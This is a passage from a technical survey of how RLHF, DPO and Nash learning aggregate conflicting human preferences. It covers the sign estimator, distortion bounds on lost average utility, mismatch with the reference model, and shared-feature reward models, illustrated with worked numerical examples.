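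$V$ can differ between pairs, which does more harm than shrinking every lead by a similar amount. It is larger for pairs that include a response that divides people, so that response's wins look narrower than its mean utility justifies. This is how the response that people loved or hated lost first place despite having both the majority and the higher mean. If $V$ is small enough on every pair compared with the gap in mean utility, the fitted reward ranks the responses correctly.

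Shirali and colleagues add the variance term to the win rate that DPO predicts. To use it, a developer has to estimate $V$, but can't do so from anonymous labels. In the 60 percent example, the labels look the same in both populations, although $V$ is zero in the first and about 10 in the second.

Two labels from the same person do reveal something about it. Let $J_1$ be the probability that a random person who judges the pair twice chooses a both times, and $J_2$ the probability that they choose a and then b. Their sum is the win rate, and

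$$V\approx\frac{J_1-(J_1+J_2)^2}{\sigma'(\bar\Delta)^2}$$

The numerator is the variance of people's individual choice probabilities. In the first population, $J_1$ is 36 percent and the numerator is zero. In the second, $J_1$ is 53 percent, which reveals the disagreement, but the formula gives a $V$ of only 2.8 there because it also relies on disagreement being small. A developer wouldn't have to repeat questions to estimate $J_1$ and $J_2$. Shirali and colleagues predict both with a model trained on pairs of labels that the same annotator gave to different comparisons.

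A developer who has a label from every group of users on every pair can recover mean utility exactly, even when disagreement is large, by keeping only the pairs on which all the groups agree. Suppose one group chooses response A over response B 90 percent of the time and the other chooses it 20 percent of the time. Both choose A with probability 0.18 and both choose B with probability 0.08, so the odds of A among unanimous labels are 2.25. These odds are the product of the two groups' odds, so their logarithm, 0.81, is the sum of the two groups' gaps in utility, and half of that is the mean gap. In this example, the method discards 74 percent of the data. Shirali and colleagues consider losses that depend on the responses only through the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give them. They prove that with more than three groups, no such loss can use the labels from pairs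 on which the groups disagree and still converge to the right policy.

They tested the method by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on a chat dataset that they relabelled for three artificial groups, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary pooled reward model agreed with the groups' mean on 89.6 percent of test pairs, and training on unanimous labels raised this to 93.9 percent. For DPO, agreement rose from 67.4 to 71.7 percent. They got the unanimous labels by redrawing the three groups' choices until all three agreed, which a developer couldn't do with real annotators who hold firm opinions.

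### Independent personal tastes

The learned reward can follow average utility even when people disagree widely, if the disagreement has the same distribution for every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for the case where each person's utility for a response is a common quality plus an independent personal deviation, with all the deviations drawn from one distribution. The data are then monotone, and the pooled reward ranks responses by their common quality. This is the same as ranking them by mean utility, because the two differ only by a constant.

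The theorem assumes independence, but the proof only needs the deviations for any two responses to have the same joint distribution as those for any other two. The result therefore still holds if some people value every response highly. The deviations can also be skewed, since the difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is symmetric. The theorem does require that some people be nearly indifferent between any two equally good responses. Otherwise, a small advantage in mean utility might not change anyone's choice.

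The theorem doesn't cover populations in which some responses divide people more than others. In another of the paper's examples, 60 percent of people value a at 10 and the rest at 0, 90 percent value b at 3 and the rest at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The means are 6, 2.8 and 2. Majorities prefer a to b and a to c by 60 to 40, and b to c by 90 to 10, so the majority ranking matches the ranking by mean utility. But the Borda scores are 1.2, 1.3 and 0.5, and the pooled reward puts b first. Shirali and colleagues found a similar gap in the electric-vehicle survey, where "not at all likely", the Republicans' favourite answer, had the highest estimated mean but not the highest Borda score.

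### Symmetric disagreement

In the example with means of 6, 2.8 and 2, the majorities prefer the options with higher mean utility, and only the sizes of the win rates are misleading. Majorities always do this in a broad class of populations. If people make no errors, a majority prefers a to b when the median person's $\Delta$ is positive. If the values of $\Delta$ are also symmetric around their mean, the median equals the mean, so the majority's choice has the higher mean utility.

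We can check that noise doesn't spoil this. Suppose a response y has features $\phi(y)$, such as its length and level of detail, and a person with weights $\beta$ values it at $\beta\cdot\phi(y)$. The weights vary across people according to a normal distribution with mean $\bar\beta$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and each person chooses according to Bradley-Terry. Economists call this the Gaussian mixed logit and use it widely to model varied tastes. With $d=\phi(a)-\phi(b)$, the gap $\Delta=\beta\cdot d$ is normal with mean and variance

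$$m=\bar\beta\cdot d,\qquad s^2=d^{\top}\Sigma\,d$$

The win rate is the average of $\sigma(m+sZ)$ for a standard normal $Z$. Since $Z$ and $-Z$ are equally likely and $\sigma(m-sZ)=1-\sigma(sZ-m)$,

$$P(a\text{ beats }b)-\tfrac12=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(sZ+m)-\sigma(sZ-m)\big]$$

The bracket is positive if $m>0$ and negative if $m<0$, whatever $s$ is. The majority's choice therefore has the higher mean utility.

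The size of the win rate depends on $s$ as well as $m$. If $s=2$, a response whose mean utility is higher by 1 wins 64.8 percent of the time. If $s=0.2$, a response whose mean utility is higher by only 0.7 wins 66.7 percent of the time. A method that infers the utility gap from the win rate will estimate a larger gap for the second pair, although its gap is smaller.

Only the symmetry of the normal distribution matters here. Two groups of equal size are always symmetric, since they lie at equal distances on either side of the mean. In the example from Shirali and colleagues, one group values three responses at 6, 1 and 4 and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the means are 4.5, 5 and 4. The majority preference matches the order of the means for every pair. Yet if annotators compare every pair equally often, the Borda scores are 1.07, 1.02 and 0.90, and the pooled reward ranks the first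 response above the second, even though the second has the higher mean.

### The sign estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, turn this observation into a training method. They keep the pooled data and the reward model but replace the ordinary loss, known as cross-entropy, with

$$L_{\text{sign}}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

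Each label counts −1 if the reward ranks the chosen response $y_c$ higher and +1 if it ranks the rejected response $y_r$ higher, regardless of the size of the gap. If a beats b with probability $p$, ranking a above b contributes $-(2p-1)$ to the average loss and ranking b above a contributes $2p-1$, so the loss is lower when the reward ranks the majority's choice higher. For the five voters, the ranking with the lowest loss is a, b, c, and the unanimous preference for b over c no longer puts b above a.

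Under symmetric disagreement, mean utility ranks every pair as the majority does, so no reward can have a lower loss. Any other reward with the same loss must also match the majority on every pair that annotators compare, except where the population is exactly tied. With unlimited data, the sign estimator therefore recovers the order of mean utilities, provided the reward model can represent it. Unlike the Borda order, this order doesn't depend on how often annotators compare each pair. The majority vote in Copeland RLHF would recover the same order, but it needs several labels per pair. The sign estimator can work with one, because the reward model learns from many pairs with similar features.

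The paper assumes symmetry for each response separately, which isn't enough. Suppose three equal groups value a at 1.1, 2.1 and 3.1, and b at 2, 3 and 1. The values of each response are symmetric around their mean, and a has the higher mean, 2.1 against 2. But two of the groups prefer b by 0.9 and the third prefers a by 2.1, so b wins about 51 percent of comparisons. The proof needs the difference between the two responses' deviations from their means to be symmetric. This holds in the paper's linear version, which assumes that the whole vector of weights $\beta$ varies symmetrically around $\bar\beta$.

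In that linear version, the sign estimator recovers the direction of $\bar\beta$ if the compared responses differ in enough ways. The angle between the estimated and true directions shrinks roughly in proportion to $n^{-1/3}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as many comparisons, whereas it takes four times as many with most simple estimators, whose errors shrink like $n^{-1/2}$. Other estimators that allow for varied tastes are a more relevant comparison. Aouad and colleagues report that, in equally general settings, the errors of those estimators shrink like $n^{-1/d}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features, halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. The $n^{-1/3}$ rate needs further assumptions, including limits on how far responses can differ and a minimum share of people whose tastes are close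 to the average in every direction.

These results concern the reward with the lowest possible loss, which is hard to find. The loss changes only in jumps, when two responses swap places in the ranking, so its gradient is zero between jumps and can't be used to reduce it. Exact minimisation is NP-hard in general. The obvious convex substitute, the logistic loss, is just cross-entropy again. Aouad and colleagues instead replace $\operatorname{sign}(t)$ with the smooth function $2\sigma(\lambda t)-1$ and increase $\lambda$ during training, but the theorems don't guarantee that this finds the minimum.

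Aouad and colleagues also explain why cross-entropy can miss the average direction when disagreement is symmetric. If the feature differences $X$ between compared responses are normally distributed, the ordinary fit recovers the direction of

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X\cdot\beta)\big]$$

Since $\sigma'=\sigma(1-\sigma)$, $w(\beta)$ is the average variance of that person's choices. People who choose almost at random get the most weight and decisive people get the least.

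Suppose half the users give detail a weight of 2 and jokes a weight of −1, while the other half give detail 0 and jokes 1. The average weights are 1 for detail and 0 for jokes. If the two features vary independently with variance 1, $w$ is 0.14 for the first half, who are more decisive, and 0.21 for the second. Cross-entropy would then give jokes about 0.23 times the weight it gives detail, so training would favour jokes although the population is neutral about them on average. The sign estimator would give jokes no weight, and so would cross-entropy if people's weights on detail were unrelated to their weights on jokes.

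The paper goes further and claims that cross-entropy ignores people with extremely strong preferences, but $w(\beta)$ falls only in inverse proportion to preference strength, so the product $w(\beta)\beta$ levels off instead of vanishing. Doubling the strength of a decisive person's preferences doubles their contribution to mean utility but hardly changes the pooled reward.

The summary of the 2026 version of *The Sign Estimator*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the paper's conditions "natural". Symmetry is plausible for a taste such as length, where some people want more than the average and others want less. It is much less plausible when a response slightly pleases most people and seriously harms a few. The 2025 paper opens with such a case, in which 70 percent of users value a response at 1 more than the alternative and 30 percent value it at $M$ less. For any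 $M$ of 3 or more, the alternative has the higher average utility, but the response still wins more than half of its comparisons, however large $M$ becomes. The paper presents this as a failure of cross-entropy, but the sign estimator would make the same mistake because it follows the majority. The Pell Grant example has the same structure, and changing the loss would not restore the grant information.

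## How much average utility can be lost in the worst case

No method can always find the response with the highest mean utility from anonymous comparisons, but a wrong choice may cost a little or a lot. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss. They suppose that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and chooses according to Bradley-Terry with their own values $u$:

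$$P(\text{this person chooses }a\text{ over }b)=\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(a)-u(b)]\big)$$

They call $\beta$ the temperature, although a higher $\beta$ means less noise. $\beta$ is the same for everyone, and it isn't the penalty weight in the training objective. If people choose a worthless response over an ideal one 1 percent of the time, $\beta$ is $\log 99$, or about 4.6.

Write $\bar u(\pi)$ for the mean utility of a policy. The distortion of a training method is

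$$\sup\;\frac{\max_{\pi}\bar u(\pi)}{\bar u(\pi_{\text{method}})}$$

where the maximum covers all policies within the allowed KL divergence of the reference model, and the supremum covers all populations, reference models and limits. The number of comparisons is unlimited. A distortion of 2 guarantees at least half the mean utility of the best policy under the same limit. Adding a constant to someone's values changes this ratio, though not their choices, so the measure takes "worth nothing" as a meaningful level.

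### What noisy choices reveal

Suppose 51 percent of people prefer a to b by 0.01 and the other 49 percent prefer b by 1. If everybody always chose their favourite, a would win 51 percent of comparisons. But with $\beta=4.6$, the first group is almost indifferent and chooses a only 51 percent of the time, while the second chooses b 99 percent of the time. So b, which has the higher average utility, wins 73 percent of all comparisons.

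Gölz and colleagues cite older results showing that without such noise, when preferences are strict, Borda and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. The best rule that always picks a single winner has a distortion that grows with the square of the number of responses. With individual Bradley-Terry choices, the distortion no longer depends on the number of responses.

If choice probabilities rose in a straight line with the difference in value, win rates would depend only on mean utilities, and a method could find the best response. But $\sigma$ is steep near zero and flattens out, so a strong preference moves the win rate by less per unit of utility than a weak one. The slope at zero is $\beta/4$. The average slope from a difference of 0 to a difference of 1 is $\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12$. The ratio of the two slopes measures how far $\sigma$ is from a straight line:

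$$\kappa(\beta)=\frac{\beta/4}{\sigma(\beta)-\frac12}=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

It is 1.08 at $\beta=1$, 2.34 at $\beta=4.6$ and 5.00 at $\beta=10$, and it approaches $\beta/2$ as $\beta$ grows.

Bounding $\sigma$ by these two slopes for each person and then averaging gives an inequality for any two policies:

$$P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')-\tfrac12\;\le\;\tfrac{\beta}{4}\,\bar u(\pi)-\big(\sigma(\beta)-\tfrac12\big)\,\bar u(\pi')$$

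If $\pi$ wins at least half of its comparisons with $\pi'$, the left side isn't negative, so $\bar u(\pi)$ is at least $\bar u(\pi')/\kappa(\beta)$. So $\pi$ can still have lower average utility than $\pi'$, but by at most a factor of $\kappa(\beta)$.

### The loss that no method avoids

Let $\beta=4.6$ again, and suppose 18.7 percent of people value response a at 1 and every other response at 0. The remaining people value a at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The small group chooses a almost every time, and the large group leans slightly against it. These effects cancel, so in a comparison between any two responses, each is chosen half the time.

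Mean utility is 0.187 for a and 0.081 for each of the others. Every comparison is a coin flip, so no method can tell which response is a. If there are many responses, a method will almost certainly pick one of the others, and mean utility will be lower by a factor of 2.3. We can bring this factor as close to $\kappa(\beta)$ as we like by replacing 0.1 with smaller values and adjusting the group sizes so that every comparison is still a coin flip.

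This argument assumes that each person makes one comparison. If each person made several, a method might detect that the same people keep choosing *a*. Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds for any method that gives little probability to a response that loses to every other by majority. This includes Nash learning and standard RLHF with no limit on how far the model can move from the reference model.

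### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback fits no reward. It treats training as a game in which two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the margin by which their policy wins comparisons against the other's. The method returns an equilibrium strategy:

$$\pi_{\text{Nash}}\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\;\big[P(\pi\text{ beats }\pi')-P(\pi'\text{ beats }\pi)\big]$$

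Both players must stay within the same limit around the reference model. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium strategy wins at least half of its comparisons with every allowed policy. With no limit, Nash learning produces a policy that always outputs response *a* for the five voters, because *a* is the Condorcet winner. For the three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle, the policy outputs each response a third of the time.

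The policy with the highest mean utility doesn't beat $\pi_{\text{Nash}}$, so by the inequality above, its mean utility is at most $\kappa(\beta)$ times that of $\pi_{\text{Nash}}$. Nash learning therefore attains the best distortion possible. This result holds for any reference model and limit and for any way of sampling pairs, as long as annotators sometimes compare every pair. At $\beta=4.6$, it guarantees about 43 percent of the best achievable mean utility.

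### The standard method

When RLHF and DPO can move any distance from the reference model, they always output the weighted Borda winner. The proof for Borda uses the inequality twice, so its upper bound is $\kappa(\beta)^2$, or 5.5 at $\beta=4.6$. Gölz and colleagues also give a lower bound, which is always above $\kappa(\beta)$ and is about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large. It is 3.1 at $\beta=4.6$.

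The following population comes close to that lower bound. For 19 percent of people, responses a, b and c are worth 0.57, 1 and 0. For 14 percent, they are worth 1, 0 and 0.1. The remaining 67 percent value a and b at 0 and c at just over 0.1. Response a ties with b, while c narrowly beats b. If the sampling model nearly always writes b, only comparisons with b matter, so c gets the highest reward. The mean utility of c is about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for a.

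A limit can make things much worse, because the response with the highest reward may be out of reach. The policy then has to choose among responses that the reward ranks less reliably. To see how, take 100 people and keep $\beta$ at 4.6:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 4 people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 96 people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean utility | 0.192 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

Almost everyone prefers c, and a is far better than b on average. In direct comparisons, a beats b 69 percent of the time.

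Both a and b usually lose to c, but b wins slightly more often, 4.9 percent of the time compared with 4.4 percent for a. The four people choose b over c 99 percent of the time, but they are indifferent between a and c, so they choose a only half the time. This gives b a 2.0 percentage point advantage in the population's win rate. The other 96 people nearly always choose c, but they choose a over c slightly more often than b over c, which reduces b's advantage by 1.4 points.

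Now suppose c makes up 98 percent of the sampled responses, and a and b make up 1 percent each. Annotators hardly ever compare a with b, so their order depends on how each does against c. With c's reward fixed at 0, the fitted rewards are −3.00 for b and −3.04 for a.

This small mistake matters only if the policy can't write c. Suppose the reference model writes a and b equally often and c so rarely that we can ignore it. A KL limit of $\log 2$ is just enough to let the policy always write a or always write b. The reward is higher for b, so training makes the policy always write b. Mean utility is then 0.04, while always writing a would have given 0.192, which is 4.8 times as high. The reference model's mean was 0.116, so training made the model worse. Nash learning would have chosen a.

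The distortion of the standard method grows exponentially with $\beta$. Suppose $\beta=10$ and the majority values a at 0.1. Their slips in comparisons with c are now so rare that one dissenter in 5,000 is enough to put b ahead of a, and average utility falls by a factor of 500. Nash learning is guaranteed to lose at most a factor of 5 at that $\beta$. The example also requires the sampled responses to be more lopsided, with a and b together making up less than one in about 10,500. A developer could produce such data by accident, because including many near-copies of c has the same effect as sampling c many times.

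These results assume that the developer draws the two responses in a comparison independently. If the developer chooses particular pairs, distortion can be unbounded at any $\beta$. The earlier example with a chain of four responses shows how selected pairs can skew the fit.

Gölz and colleagues apply this to the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which fits Bradley-Terry to users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others. Its top model could in principle be far less useful on average than another model it ranks. Winning these comparisons is therefore weak evidence of high average utility, though the theorem doesn't show that any actual ranking is wrong.

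### When the comparisons come from the reference model

In the bad case, the comparisons are mostly about c, but the trained model can output only a or b. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the distribution that supplies the comparisons is the same as the reference model. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answer this for RLHF with clipped rewards in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (ICML 2026). They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the two distributions, not to the algorithm.

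Let $B$ be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for a response. In what they call a representative regime of the KL penalty's strength, the distortion is

$$\tilde\Theta(\beta B)$$

The symbol means that the upper and lower bounds agree up to constants and logarithmic factors. A response that is a thousand times as common in one distribution as in the other contributes 6.9 to $B$, and a response that is a million times as common contributes 13.8. When the distributions match, $B$ could be zero. The distortion doesn't vanish in that case, but it is at most a constant times $\beta$, the same order as for Nash learning.

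Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, state that this last result holds when the developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the reference model, $\beta$ is at least 1, and the comparisons used to fit the reward are unlimited. They add that the result matches the growth rate of the best distortion but not its exact value. Nash learning therefore still has the sharper guarantee.

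We can already show part of why matching helps. If the comparisons come from the reference model, a response's weighted Borda score is its win rate against that model. Training shifts probability towards responses with higher scores, so the average score starts at one half and can only rise. The trained policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference model, and by the inequality above its mean utility is at least $1/\kappa(\beta)$ times the reference model's. This argument fails in the bad case, where always writing b wins only 41 percent of comparisons with the reference model.

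That argument compares the trained policy only with its starting point. Comparing it with the best allowed policy is harder because the sizes of the rewards matter as well as their order. The policy can diverge only a limited amount from its starting point, and training uses that divergence where it raises the reward most.

Clipping limits those sizes by truncating the fitted rewards before the policy is trained on them. Suppose the developer raises any reward more than 2 below the highest until it is exactly 2 below. In the bad case, a and b both end up at −2, which removes the misleading gap of 0.03, and training leaves the two in equal proportions. Mean utility stays at 0.116, so the loss falls from a factor of 4.8 to 1.7. Clipping would remove a correct gap between two poor responses just as readily, but it is useful here because the gap between two responses that almost always lose depends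 on rare choices.

The mismatch in the bad case is also extreme. If the reference model writes c once in a million responses, the policy uses much of its allowance on c, which has by far the highest reward. Even without clipping, its mean utility is 0.169, compared with 0.205 for the best allowed policy, a loss of a factor of 1.2. For the trained model to write b 90 percent of the time, the reference model would have to write c only about once in $10^{87}$ responses. Gölz and colleagues set the reference model's probability of c below $e^{-2e^{\beta}}$ in their general proof. The logarithm of the ratio is then exponential in $\beta$, so their exponential loss is compatible with a bound of $\beta B$.

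The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme". It is harder to say how often real mismatches are extreme. A developer who samples both responses from the reference model and compares them without filtering them meets the condition, but one who uses a public dataset of other models' responses doesn't. Because $B$ concerns whole responses, small differences between models add up. If each token in a 500-token response is on average 5 percent more likely under one model than under the other, that response alone contributes 24 to $B$. A bound of $\beta B$ then guarantees very little, although the actual loss may be small.

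### Typical populations and minorities

Distortion describes the worst population anyone can construct, and the constructions above depend on a careful balance. The worst case for Nash learning also requires serious disagreement. Let $R$ be the extra mean utility that people would get if each received their own favourite response instead of the best single policy. Brodkey and colleagues prove that

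$$\bar u(\pi_{\text{Nash}})\;\ge\;\max_\pi\bar u(\pi)-\big(\kappa(\beta)-1\big)R$$

Suppose the best single policy has a mean utility of 0.80, and giving each person their own favourite would raise it to 0.85. At $\beta=4.6$, Nash learning then achieves at least 0.73, so it loses at most a factor of 1.09 instead of 2.34. The paper proves no such bound for the standard method.

All of these guarantees depend on the noise in people's choices reflecting how strongly they feel, so Zhao and colleagues' doubt about whether it does applies here too. As $\beta$ grows without limit, everyone always chooses the response they prefer, however slight the preference, and even the guarantee for Nash learning disappears. A low $\beta$ gives a better guarantee, but it also makes choices noisier, so the developer needs more comparisons to get close to that guarantee.

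Average utility can also be high when a minority is badly served. In the bad case, a policy free to always write c has a mean utility of 0.96 and no distortion, yet the four people who like b get no utility. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) makes a related distinction between the aggregate loss that Gölz and colleagues measure and the effect of one participant or group on another.

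Brodkey and colleagues looked at both issues using ratings of four coffees from 3,369 people. They simulated one comparison per person and always let the higher-rated coffee win, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. For six overlapping groups, defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise, they compared the group's mean utility with what the best mix of coffees for that group would give. Nash learning lost the worst-off group a factor of 1.28 on average, far from the unlimited loss that the theory allows. But serving the four coffees at random lost a factor of only 1.12. Nash learning raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several of the groups.

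Their own method uses group membership to serve different mixes to different people, which reduced the loss to 1.08. In theory, it guarantees every group a distortion of $\kappa(\beta)$ relative to the best single policy for that group, even if the groups overlap and each person supplies only one comparison. The developer has to choose the groups before training and know which ones each user belongs to.

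## What sharing one reward function across prompts gains and costs

Most of the theorems so far let each response's score be set independently. A real reward model can't do this because it describes each prompt and response with a list of numbers, called features, and computes a score from them with the same weights for every prompt. The developer needs these shared weights to score responses that nobody has compared. Sharing also makes much better use of scarce labels, but it can produce rankings that every annotator would reject.

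### Pooling evidence about one response

The advantage appears even with a single prompt. The alternative to a score is a general preference model, which predicts how often people prefer one response to another. Nash learning uses such a model because it can represent majority cycles. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, work out how many extra labels this flexibility requires.

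They take $K$ responses to one prompt, with $n$ independent labels on every pair, and assume that each response has a true score $r_i$. To keep the calculation simple, they use a straight line instead of the logistic curve:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\tfrac12+r_i-r_j$$

The scores add up to zero and lie between −¼ and ¼. The pair-by-pair estimate of a win rate is simply the share $\bar p_{ij}$ of the $n$ labels that favour $i$ over $j$. The pooled estimate first computes a score for each response from all of its comparisons,

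$$\hat r_i=\frac1K\sum_{j\neq i}\big(\bar p_{ij}-\tfrac12\big)$$

and then predicts $\tfrac12+\hat r_i-\hat r_j$, cut off at 0 and 1. The score is a rescaled Borda score. It is right on average, because adding up $r_i-r_j$ over all $j$ gives $Kr_i$.

A standard bound on averages of independent labels (Hoeffding's inequality) then limits the largest error over all pairs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that error is at most

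$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(K(K-1)/\delta)}{2n}}\ \text{ pair by pair,}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{2(K-1)\log(2K/\delta)}{nK^2}}\ \text{ with pooling.}$$

For nine responses, 100 labels per pair and $\delta=0.05$, the bounds are 19 and 11 percentage points. For 100 responses, they are 25 and 4 points. The ratio of the first bound to the second grows roughly as $\sqrt K$.

A direct calculation gives the same growth as the upper bounds, which could differ even if the actual errors didn't. When the responses are nearly tied, the variance of the pair-by-pair estimate is $1/(4n)$ and that of the pooled estimate is $1/(2nK)$. With 100 responses, the pair-by-pair method would need 50 times as many labels to be equally precise. Formenti and colleagues conclude that a general preference model may leave larger errors for the policy to exploit. Real preference models are neural networks that also share weights, so the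 difference could be much smaller in practice.

The calculation assumes that true scores exist, and for the five voters they don't. With unlimited labels, the pooled estimate predicts that a beats b 43 percent of the time, a beats c 77 percent and b beats c 83 percent. Each prediction is wrong by 17 percentage points, while the pair-by-pair estimates become exact. With up to three labels per pair, the pooled estimate of a's win rate against b still has the lower average squared error, but it is worse at finding the winner. With one label per pair, a single label matches the majority's preference for a over b 60 percent of the time, while the pooled scores put a ahead only 36 percent of the time.

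### Margin and connectivity

Shared features extend this pooling to different prompts. Pukdee and colleagues bound how accurately a reward function of any given form can match a target reward when it is fitted to a limited number of comparisons. The bound depends on two properties of the task.

One is the margin, the difference $\Delta^*$ between the target rewards of two responses. If the learned difference $\hat\Delta$ is off by less than the margin, the learned reward orders the pair correctly. For any threshold $k$, it follows that

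$$\text{accuracy}\;\ge\;P\big(|\Delta^*|\ge k\big)-\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)^2\big]}{k^2}$$

If 90 percent of pairs differ by at least 1 and the mean squared error is 0.04, the reward orders at least 86 percent of pairs correctly.

The more people disagree about a pair, the smaller the fitted difference in reward. The difference is 2.20 when people split 90 to 10, but only 0.41 when they split 60 to 40. A pooled reward is therefore most likely to make random mistakes on the pairs people dispute, in addition to any systematic error from the Bradley-Terry assumption.

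The other property is connectivity, which controls the mean squared error in that bound. For a general class of rewards, it is

$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{compared pairs}}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\operatorname{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f-g)}$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are any two rewards the model could learn, $\Delta f$ is the difference in $f$ between the two responses in a comparison, and the variance is taken among responses to the same prompt. Connectivity $\lambda$ is low if two rewards can nearly agree on everything annotators compared and still disagree on the test responses. If annotators only compare answers of equal length, two rewards that differ only in the weight they give to length fit the data equally well, so $\lambda$ is zero and no amount of such data can show which is right. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, $\lambda$ measures how much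 the compared responses differ in the direction of feature space where they differ least. The bound on the error is inversely proportional to $\lambda$.

To test the role of the margin, Pukdee and colleagues generated comparisons among 16 items from a known reward with values between −1 and 1. They made a second version that kept the items in the same order but spaced their rewards evenly, which raised the smallest gap to 0.125. Small neural networks learned the evenly spaced reward much more accurately when comparisons were scarce. The advantage was largest on pairs whose original rewards were closest, and shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

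Another experiment kept the reward fixed and varied the rejected responses from obviously poor to very good. Both extremes lowered connectivity. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. $\lambda$ describes the two rewards that are hardest to tell apart, and the target may not be one of them.

They also chose the rejected responses to maximize connectivity. This improved accuracy when the rewards were far apart but not when they were close together. A developer can therefore improve a reward by comparing a wider variety of responses, but this does little to help rank responses whose rewards are close. All of this assumes a target reward, which may not exist if people's tastes conflict.

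### Many values in one model

*Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?* (Im and Li, 2024) examines how the amount of data must grow when one model has to learn many values. Its running example comes from Anthropic's persona dataset, which contains statements that fit or contradict traits such as risk aversion. The model has to answer whether it would say a given statement. For a risk-averse persona, the right answer is yes to "I prefer to play it safe" and no to a statement about enjoying large risks.

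In the theory, each of $K$ values has two clusters of prompts, one for statements that fit the value and one for statements that contradict it. In the model's internal representation, the clusters for value $i$ lie around $b+c_i$ and $b-c_i$. The vector $b$ is common to all prompts, and the directions $c_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Every prompt in a cluster has the same preferred answer and the same rejected answer, each a single token. DPO trains only the model's last layer, using $Q$ examples per cluster.

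Under these assumptions, training on one comparison changes the reward gap on another in proportion to the product of two numbers. The first is 2 if both comparisons prefer and reject the same tokens, 0 if they have no token in common, and −2 if they prefer opposite tokens. The second is the dot product of the two prompts' representations. Labels on similar prompts reinforce each other if they agree. If prompts about different values have representations that point in different directions, and their answers use different tokens, learning one value hardly affects the others.

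After a limited amount of training, the share of new comparisons that the model orders wrongly is at most

$$2KQ^2e^{-Q/45}$$

For ten values, the upper bound on the error falls below 5 percent at about 880 examples per value. For 100 values, it does so at about 990. The number of examples per value therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of values, although the total grows about elevenfold. Im and Li describe the logarithmic growth as necessary, but an upper bound can show only that it is enough.

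The theorem also holds only with a certain probability. The guaranteed lower limit on that probability is

$$1-8KQ^{9/4}\exp\!\Big(-\min\Big\{\frac{c\sqrt Q}{5},\frac{Q^{3/4}}{256}\Big\}\Big)$$

for some constant $c$. For ten values, this is negative until $Q$ exceeds roughly 160,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing at 880 examples. The conditions on the representation are strict too. They keep a typical prompt within about 0.07 of its cluster's centre, while the two centres for a value are 2 apart.

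The experiments support the general picture more than the exact rate. In Llama-2-7B, the representations of different personas were nearly at right angles to each other once Im and Li subtracted the common part. They then trained all the model's weights on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. With more personas, the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew more slowly, both on the training statements and on new ones.

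"Diverse" has a narrow meaning in this theory, because no two people give opposite labels to the same prompt. Each value has its own prompts, and each prompt has one right answer. If 60 percent of annotators preferred the cautious answer to a prompt and 40 percent the risky one, the same equations would give a reward gap between the two answers where $\sigma$ of the gap is 0.6, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry fitting. The theorem explains how one model can learn honesty, caution and many other traits together, but not how one reward could satisfy people who disagree about caution.

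### Reversing a unanimous preference

If each response's score can be set independently and every pair of responses is compared equally often, a reward fitted to everyone's pooled comparisons always scores one response above another when everyone prefers it. Ge and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can fail when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Halpern and colleagues point out that training only a final layer on top of a frozen language model produces this kind of reward.

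The theorem covers any method that fits a reward $r$ by minimising the sum of the losses $\ell\big(r(\text{rejected})-r(\text{chosen})\big)$ over everyone's comparisons, as long as some value of $\ell$ is lower than $\ell(0)$ and $\ell$ is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. The Bradley-Terry loss and the hinge loss used in many classifiers both meet these conditions. For every such loss, there are features and a population for which the fitted reward ranks one response above another even though everyone prefers the second. Switching to another standard loss therefore doesn't remove the problem.

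For example, suppose five people compare every pair of the four answers below, and the reward can use only the number of lines and typos in each. Four people prefer longer answers and one prefers shorter ones. All five dislike typos, but they care more about the differences in length between these answers.

| Answer | Lines | Typos | Rank for the four | Rank for the fifth | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
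| Short answer | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Paragraph | 8 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Same paragraph, extra typo | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Full page | 40 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1.84 |

The best Bradley-Terry fit adds 0.048 to the reward for each line and 0.116 for each typo. It ranks the paragraph with two typos above the one with a single typo, though all five people prefer the one with a single typo.

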